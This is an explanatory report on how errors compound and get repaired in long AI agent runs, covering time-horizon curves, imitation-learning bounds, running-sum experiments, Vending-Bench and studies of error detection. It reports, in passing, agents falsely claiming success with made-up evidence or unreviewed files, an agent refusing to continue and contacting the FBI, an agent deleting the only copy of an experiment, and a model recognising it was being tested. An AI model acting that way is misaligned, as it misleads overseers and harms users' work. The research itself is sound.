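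Tasks in METR's suite do differ this much. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks, six attempts would have all given the same result on only about 3% of them, rather than two-thirds.

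Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that a mixture of tasks could hide a constant hazard rate on each one. Humans had a 50% success rate at about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. However, Ord noted that the human curve also combines people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. The gap between a κ of 0.37 for humans and 0.6 for models is therefore weak evidence that people recover better.

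Errors in the human times also lower the estimated κ, because recording the wrong length for a task blurs the relation between length and success. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A rough calculation suggests that errors of this size would make a true κ of 1 look like about 0.8, so they could explain part of the shortfall but probably not all of it. When METR tried to correct for these errors, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon rose from about a tenth of its 50% horizon to a sixth.

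Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extra task length adds almost no risk within the flat range and noticeably more beyond it, a pattern that fits neither a constant hazard rate nor a steadily falling one.

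A fitted curve predicts success on a new task from the same mixture equally well whatever produced it, but the cause matters to an operator watching a run. In the two-group example, an hour without failure makes it much more likely that the task is easy, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable. If the task is hard, the chance of failure in the next minute is still 10%.

### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

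In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton suggests that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one especially hard part, and that the result depends on whether the agent can handle that part. He drops the idea that failures build up over time.

In his model, the task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and the agent draws a number that represents its ability. Whichever side has the highest value wins. All the draws are equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of them:

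P(success) = T50 / (T50 + t)

An agent with a ten-hour horizon therefore succeeds on 91% of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and a third of 20-hour tasks. The formula matches the Bradley–Terry model of contests such as chess, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths. It is also METR's log-logistic curve with the slope β fixed at 1, so Hilton could test it against the slopes METR had already fitted. The slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most of the models' slopes were a little below 1, as he would expect if the task lengths contained errors. The human slope was 0.56.

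If we calculate a hazard rate from this curve anyway, it falls. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, it goes from 10% per hour at the start to 5% at ten hours and 2.5% at 30 hours. The model doesn't include the agent getting worse or better during a run, so a falling hazard rate doesn't prove that agents become safer as they go.

Hilton acknowledged that his model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one, just as the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model the agent as facing the subtasks one at a time, each with its own random chance of success. This would give the constant-hazard model if the chances were all equal, and something like Hilton's if one were very low. Hilton agreed in principle that longer tasks have both more subtasks and harder ones, but he thought the data were too noisy to fit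 the extra parameters.

A second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding if the agent failed because of random slips that could happen anywhere in the task, but it will probably fail at the same place if one part of the task is beyond the agent's ability. The GPT-5 results suggest that a large share of failures in METR's suite are of this second kind.

### Lengthening the same task

A more direct test is to take one task and make it longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark named HORIZON. The paper defines a task's length as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't add to it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions.

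The study lengthens tasks in two ways. It adds required steps, such as permission checks or additional filters, to operating-system and database tasks. For web tasks and simulated robot tasks, it combines several independent tasks into one, so the agent must also switch between them and check that one hasn't disturbed another. The study collected more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

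Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, but the length at which it fell varied widely between settings. One robot agent reliably moved a coloured cube in one step but failed completely when the task required three steps in a row. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on one step would still succeed 73% of the time on three. Web agents could remain dependable over a similar number of steps. A hazard rate measured in one setting therefore poorly predicts the rate in another, and in some settings the rate seems to rise with task length instead of falling.

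This doesn't contradict the Weibull results, because METR compares different tasks, and mixing easy and hard ones can lower the apparent hazard rate. HORIZON starts from the same base tasks, which removes much of that effect. The two also define a long task differently. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas HORIZON builds its combined tasks from independent parts.

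HORIZON doesn't completely isolate the effect of length either, because an added permission check may be harder than the original steps, and combining tasks creates new coordination problems. A sharper fall in success could come from these changes or from an error rate that rises during the run, such as the one in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*.

Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to separate such causes by having a language model label each failed run. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint given earlier, became dominant as tasks got longer. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since the check against human experts covered only 40 trajectories and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. But if the pattern holds, agents fail on long runs in ways they rarely do on short ones, and a hazard rate estimated from short tasks will not account for those failures.

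## How one error makes later errors more likely

In a long run, an agent works with the results of its own mistakes. A misread reply or a false belief about an order stays in the context, and later steps build on it. The product law doesn't account for this. Robotics researchers developed a theory of the problem years before language-model agents existed, and more recent experiments have tested for the same effect in language models.

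### The quadratic bound

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the driver did from the view of the road, treating each recorded moment separately. But the recordings mostly show situations that a good driver gets into. A program that drifts towards the edge of the road soon sees views that no recording contains, and its error rate on those views could be anything.

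Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose a run has T steps, a wrong step costs at most 1, and the learner's average error rate is ε in the situations the expert meets. The chance that the learner has made its first mistake by a given step is at most the sum of the error rates so far, which can't exceed Tε. In the worst case, every step after that mistake is wrong too. Each of the T steps then adds an expected cost of at most Tε:

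extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε

Doubling the length of the run quadruples this bound, whereas the expected number of independent errors, Tε, only doubles.

In the standard case of 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100 wrong steps, so every step could be wrong. A learner could reach it by always failing at the first step, because one failure in 100 steps is an average error rate of 1%. If the risk of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and every step after that mistake is wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 37, compared with one if errors were independent.

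The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the expected number of mistakes does grow quadratically with the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. His formula gives about 29 expected mistakes for the standard case. Going from 10 steps to 20 raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.5 to 1.9, almost fourfold. Growth slows in longer runs because a run can't have more mistakes than steps.

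The chance of a run with no errors is still 37%, as in the standard case with a constant 1% risk of error per step, because the learner stays in familiar situations and errs at its usual rate until its first mistake. In the other 63% of runs, the first mistake makes later ones more likely.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains the learner on situations its own actions lead to. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

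The guarantee limits the extra cost to about uTε, where T is the number of steps in the run, ε is the error rate in the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays fixed, this limit grows in proportion to T. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole run and hands the learner one more step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step.

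In the standard case, if an expert could recover from any slip after three wrong steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be at most three. But if a slip can spoil the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again, so DAgger helps only where recovery is possible.

DAgger needs an expert who can label new situations on request and a learner that can reach low error on all of them. The number of training rounds its guarantee requires grows roughly with the length of the run. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger beat earlier methods.

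### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without an expert on call. Four conditions matter:

- The learner trains with logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving the expert's actions a high probability, instead of just counting mismatches.
- The set of policies it can learn includes the expert's own. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)
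- It uses the same parameters at every step.
- The expert is deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation.

For a fixed number of demonstrations and a fixed set of possible policies, their upper bounds on the shortfall from the expert grow with run length as follows:

| How the run earns its score | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
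| Total score on a fixed scale | No growth | Linear |
| Up to one point per step | Linear | Quadratic |

This result is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the per-step error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how much a learner learns from its demonstrations. They analyze whole trajectories and show that, under the four conditions, the chance of leaving the expert's path anywhere in the run has a limit that doesn't rise with the run's length. Multiplying that limit by a worst-case loss of T gives a bound that grows linearly with T.

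If the expert acts partly at random and every step counts toward the score, the gap between the agent and the expert can again grow with the square of the run's length, unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't widen the gap. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

Language models' basic training meets two of the conditions because it uses logarithmic loss and shares parameters across positions. But human writers are far from deterministic, and nobody knows whether a model can represent the process that produced their text. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether errors compound in practice, and Foster and colleagues think instabilities in copying are probably real.

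### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested this in language models with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that matches five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Larger models lasted more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns.

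However, the error rate rose as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues found this by scoring each turn by itself, counting it as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

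Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues the pattern in its context, the same tendency that lets it learn from examples in a prompt, so a history full of wrong answers leads it to give more of them.

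Under this scoring, a model that noticed an old mistake and corrected the total would lose the point, because its answer wouldn't follow from the previous one. This probably explains little of the fall in scores. Without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, so they were unlikely to have recomputed a total from dozens of turns.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Two differences from the other models might explain this, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task correctly rather than for predicting likely text. The set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each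 turn more or less afresh. If the reinforcement learning is responsible, it helps in a similar way to DAgger, by having the model practise on situations produced by its own output.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking Gemma3 to check the previous total at each turn helped early on, but the checks filled its context and its accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better. That suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but many real tasks depend on details from much earlier.

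A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The 2025 results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the product law, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition, and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 1,900. Sinha and colleagues warn that a model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one at a time. When they replaced the sums with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut, reasoning before answering once again made a large difference.

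### Does it happen in real tasks?

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). This evidence is much weaker than that from the running-sum experiment. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, and an agent may do that simply because it doesn't know how to do the task.

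*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task, which largely removes that problem. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee defines a task's usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of its successful runs. A call to any other tool is off the path.

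After a call that strayed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, against a baseline of 18.1%. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift that builds until the run fails. Successful and failed runs followed the usual path about equally closely in the first half. A gap became detectable only at the three-quarter mark and was clearest at the end.

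The effect is real but looks too brief to ruin a run by itself. If only the previous call matters, the extra risk falls from 23 percentage points after one call to about 5 after two and 1 after three. The average detour would last about 1.7 calls, compared with 1.2 if calls were independent. Errors clustered nearly as much in successful runs as in failed ones (20.7 points against 24.7). Some of this clustering may also be harmless or mechanical, since a detour can need several calls and agents retried the same tool after 47% of errors.

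The late gap could also be a result of failure rather than its cause, because a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the stage that calls for the last few tools on the usual path. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its path and its success. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this is a projection from existing data, not the result of a trial.

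### Runs that collapse

Much longer runs show a more dramatic pattern. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and have a sub-agent fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. It made a profit in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did in four. Most other models did much worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, had one good run and four that failed within days.

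The collapses often began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, although they might come later that day. The sub-agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine, a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure and announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. With its recent context full of these useless messages, it was in much the same position as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, though nobody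 tested whether correcting the history would have made it call its tools again.

Recoveries were rare. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then reread an email, noticed its date and restocked the machine.

A full context doesn't seem to explain the collapses. The harness kept only the last 30,000 tokens of a run that used about 25 million, which illustrates the distinction Chen and colleagues draw between a long task and a long context. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after this memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it did. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but GPT-4o mini also did better with a memory of 10,000 tokens than with one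 of 60,000. That fits self-conditioning, because old mistakes drop out of a short memory sooner, but it also fits the simpler idea that models handle long inputs badly.

Newer models do far better on the successor, which runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which created both tests, lists average final balances of $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 on the leaderboard in its *Vending-Bench 2*. Whether these margins are standard deviations or standard errors, they are too small for any run by either model to have ended near zero.

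Progress hasn't been steady, though. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than its predecessor. Even the best balance is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

One persistent belief can also harm a run without making it collapse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Claude Fable 5.2 in 12th place. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It then suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint an exam question, and it was partly right about the traps. It also placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. If the suspicion caused the timid trading, many poor decisions had a common cause, and their errors would be correlated even if none led to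 the next.

### Why outcomes can have two peaks

Under the product law, errors build up smoothly, and most runs of the same length have a similar number of them. If one error makes later ones more likely, some runs can go well while others go very badly. Suppose the agent in the standard case errs on 1% of its steps until an error derails it, after which it gets half of its steps wrong and never recovers.

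| Share of errors that derail the agent | No errors | 1–5 errors | 6–20 errors | More than 20 errors | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (product law) | 37% | 63% | 0.05% | practically 0 | 1 |
| One in ten | 37% | 55% | 3% | 6% | 3.3 |
| All | 37% | 4% | 14% | 45% | 19 |

The share of perfect runs is the same in every row, so a test that counts only perfect runs would not show the difference between the rows. But if someone can still rescue a run with up to five errors, nearly all runs would succeed under the product law, compared with 91% if one error in ten derails the agent and about 40% if every error does.

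When every error derails the agent, the distribution of errors per run has one peak at zero and a lower, broader one at around 40. The average is 19, but only about one run in ten has between 15 and 23 errors. If one error in ten derails the agent, the derailed runs form a long tail instead of a clear second peak, because derailment can come at almost any point. Even so, about three-quarters of all errors occur in the 10% of runs that derail.

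The effect of run length also depends on whether one error makes later errors more likely. Over 200 steps, 13% of runs are perfect in every case. Under the product law, which treats errors as independent, fewer than 2% of runs have more than five errors, but if every error derails the agent, 80% have more than 20.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks, like METR's, can also produce two peaks, so two peaks don't prove that one error causes another. In Lee's data, 12.5% of model-task pairs succeeded in all three runs, 65% failed in all three, and 22.5% had mixed results. If every pair had had the same chance of success, 54% would have had mixed results, so differences in difficulty must explain most of the split.

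Vending-Bench is better evidence on this point because the same model, given the same task each time, sometimes ended up with a working business and sometimes with an empty machine. But five runs per model are too few to show how often an early mistake leads to collapse.

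## Noticing and repairing errors during a run

An agent can repair some of its errors and still finish the task, whereas the product law treats every error as final. How much repair helps depends on how many errors the agent catches in time and whether its repairs work.

### A model with repair

Suppose a run is in one of three states: on track, wrong but repairable, or failed. An error takes the run off track. If the agent detects and repairs the error, the run is back on track. Otherwise the run fails, and failure is an absorbing state, meaning one that a run can't leave.

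Let ε be the error rate per step, d the share of errors that the agent detects in time, and s the share of detected errors that it repairs. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability:

P(success) = (1 − ε(1 − d × s))^n

In the standard case, ε is 1% and n is 100. This calculation assumes for now that every error is repairable, even at the five irreversible steps. If the agent detects 95% of its errors and repairs 95% of those, it repairs about 90% overall. Only about one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, and success rises from 37% to 0.999^100, or 90%. Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so it also extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

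This assumes the agent notices errors immediately. While an error remains uncorrected, later steps build on it, other people may act on it, and the agent may lose the information it needs for a repair. The table assumes that each step of delay has a 5% chance of making the error permanent, and that the agent repairs 90% of the errors that are still repairable when it notices them.

| Steps before the agent notices | Errors repaired | Runs that succeed |
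|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 74% |
| 10 | 54% | 63% |
| 17 | 38% | 53% |
| 30 | 19% | 44% |

The 5% is only an assumption. Wang and colleagues use the same value in an illustrative three-state model with a 3% error rate. In their model, the share of runs that haven't failed after 100 steps rises from about 10% to 60% when the chance of repair per step is raised from zero to 25%.

The table is still somewhat optimistic. An error near the end of a run may not show up before it ends, which would lower the 53% for a 17-step delay to 50%. Self-conditioning could lower it further.

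False alarms matter too, because most steps are correct. Suppose a check flags 90% of errors but also 5% of correct steps. In the standard case, this produces about one real alarm and five false ones per run. If the agent spoils correct work in response to one false alarm in five, it introduces about as many errors as the check catches.

### How long errors stay hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for command-line coding agents. The study covered 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025, using three harnesses and 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and human annotators checked and finalised every label.

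Researchers marked three points in each of the 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and "lock-in", after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

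The median time between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, but this doesn't measure how quickly errors become permanent. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by what the agent did afterwards, and they stress that a later repair may still have been possible. They place lock-in for the website run at step 6, although the agent could presumably have moved the finished pages to the right folder at step 23.

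Errors stayed hidden for longer in work that spanned several desktop applications. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 619 failed runs by six agents and found that errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after their cause. In these tests, the agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the screenshot showing the original mistake was often about to drop out of the context.

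The kind of error helps explain the delay. An invalid command usually produces an error message, but a wrong assumption often doesn't. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, or to acting without checking it. The most common cause was an unverified assumption about the task or its environment (31%). Hu and colleagues likewise traced 57% of failures to planning and perception.

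### Unused evidence in failed runs

A run's log may contain evidence of an error long before the agent reacts. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. They traced each failure to the earliest error that contributed to it. These errors occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

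An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or data. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, then got stuck again in a different way.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored.

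These results have several limits. Claude annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues haven't measured how well its annotations agree with human ones made under the same protocol. In the 88 runs where they could compare Claude's choice with the step that human labellers had called decisive, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time. Claude also judged whether a restore would have helped, and nobody reran the agents to test this. Almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared or outside system.

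The most important limit is that the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed and repaired its only error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Wang and colleagues also chose errors whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes any error that an agent had completely repaired. The finding that no response removed the wrong state is therefore almost true by definition, and it can't serve as a repair rate for all runs.

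Agents sometimes repaired errors even in these failed runs. In 11 of them, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human labellers had. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the error the labellers chose and then failed because of a different one.

Zhao and colleagues' data include 610 successful runs, which can be compared with the failed ones. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap comes from how they counted, because a response in a failed run counted only if it came before lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after lock-in.

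### How often do agents recover?

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives roughly 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27% succeeded.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure. They analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and bioinformatics, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The two results aren't independent, because both studies took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery finding "directional".

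In the standard case, 37% of runs contain no errors. If the other 63% had the same recovery rate of 30.5%, the total success rate would be 56%. In the repair model, this corresponds to repairing about 42% of individual errors, which is higher than the 30.5% recovery rate for runs because some runs contain more than one error.

The recovery rate varied greatly by type of task. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, their reasoning missed 76% of the mistakes, but they still solved the task 72% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. In the standard case, recovery rates of 72% and 19% would give overall success rates of 82% and 49%.

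Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing software test can reveal an error the agent missed and a passing test can confirm the repair. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including how hard they are to finish after a mistake.

Solving the task doesn't prove that the agent repaired everything, either. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some of these were in runs that counted as solved. In one, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

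Hu and colleagues measured recovery more directly by starting agents from states where a mistake had already been made. They recreated 2,250 faulty states from failed runs and had an agent take over between 0 and 25 steps after the original error, without telling it that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors at any delay. Agents got three attempts at each case, and none succeeded at least once in more than 25.5% of cases. These cases are probably harder than average, because each comes from a run in which an agent failed to recover.

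A model could be good at a task and still be bad at noticing its own mistakes. The model Kimi K3 solved 67% of one set of desktop tasks from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

Failed repairs can also take up much of a run. In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took 12. After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps, typically 21, repairing the wrong problem. Agents claimed success with made-up evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually at or after lock-in, so an agent's report that a repair worked needs checking too.

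Many agents could probably finish the task if someone else removed the error. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that computer-use agents performed better when researchers returned them to a correct earlier state than when the researchers only reset the environment.

### Can models correct themselves?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that when a model reviewed its own reasoning without outside feedback, its answers often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. One explanation is that the model mistakes correct answers for errors. If most of its answers are already right, a review that changes too many of them introduces more errors than it fixes.

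The title is out of date as a general claim about today's agents, since most of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' study included a repaired error. Even the early evidence was mixed. Wang and colleagues cite other methods from the same period that improved answers by giving the model feedback or having it answer independent checking questions.

Errors that produce no outside signal are still hard to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this in 1,920 trials with six models by inserting faults into the agents' tools. When a tool reported an error, agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When a tool returned a wrong value in the right format, they did so only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some of that 58.8% was probably luck. Asking agents to check after every call didn't close the gap between the two kinds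 of fault.

Rahman and colleagues found much the same in ordinary runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Outside feedback helps only if it tests the right thing. Wang and colleagues describe a group of agents that had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. The bug stopped users from clicking on parts of a chart. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, but nobody clicked on anything, and the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The agent reported that the bug "has been resolved" and added that its output was "just an example". The planning agent accepted this as a test result and ended the task.

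Agents' accounts of their own checks can also be unreliable. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files.

Training models to reason before they answer has had mixed effects. It appeared to prevent self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiments. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than otherwise similar models. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered no better.

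Training models to recover from errors looks more promising. Hu and colleagues collected real failures and gave a model increasingly specific hints until it completed the task. They removed the hints and trained the model on the successful continuations. On new tasks, it detected 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, and its average score for partial completion rose from 5.0% to 16.1%.

The same training also helped when the model started with no earlier mistake to repair. On one set of desktop tasks, the share it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Some of the improvement in recovery may therefore come from the model getting better at the tasks in general. Even after training, the model missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

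### Can another model find the error?

A separate model could watch the run and warn the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already locked in. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

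Finding the step that went wrong is difficult even with the whole run available. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong, then asked 20 models to do the same. The best model matched 81.6% of the labels and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs.

Every model did worse on the longest quarter of runs, with accuracy falling by 4 to 13 percentage points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 on the first error. Longer runs may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Most of the runs were far shorter than the standard case, with averages below 16 steps on all four types of task, so the results provide little evidence about finding one error among 100 steps.

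TRAVERSE, a benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, has longer runs, averaging about 30 steps in its two coding domains. None of the six large models they tested identified the exact step of the first mistake in more than a third of the failed coding runs. The best models came within three steps of it about half the time.

Even deciding whether a run had failed involved a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed software-engineering runs, but about four in ten of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs.

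Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs to find mistakes. It located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models did. When they used Scout to choose the most promising of several finished runs at the same task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (75.6% to 78.0%) and on a bioinformatics benchmark (50.1% to 53.2%). The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks, and most of Scout's training runs were on that type of task.

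These gains come from choosing between finished runs, not from repairing a run in progress. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could warn an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but they haven't tested this. Choosing between finished runs works for code in an isolated test environment, where rejected attempts do no harm. It doesn't work for a customer-service agent issuing a refund, because each attempt would issue a real refund.

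## How irreversible actions turn small error rates into rare large losses

The repair model assumed that an agent could fix any error it noticed in time, but the standard case has five irreversible steps, such as releasing a payment, where it can't. An error at any of these steps moves the run directly to failure, the model's absorbing state.

Suppose the agent still has a 1% error rate at each of its 100 steps. It repairs 90% of its errors at the 95 reversible steps and none at the five irreversible ones. A reversible step then leaves a lasting error one time in a thousand, and an irreversible step one time in a hundred:

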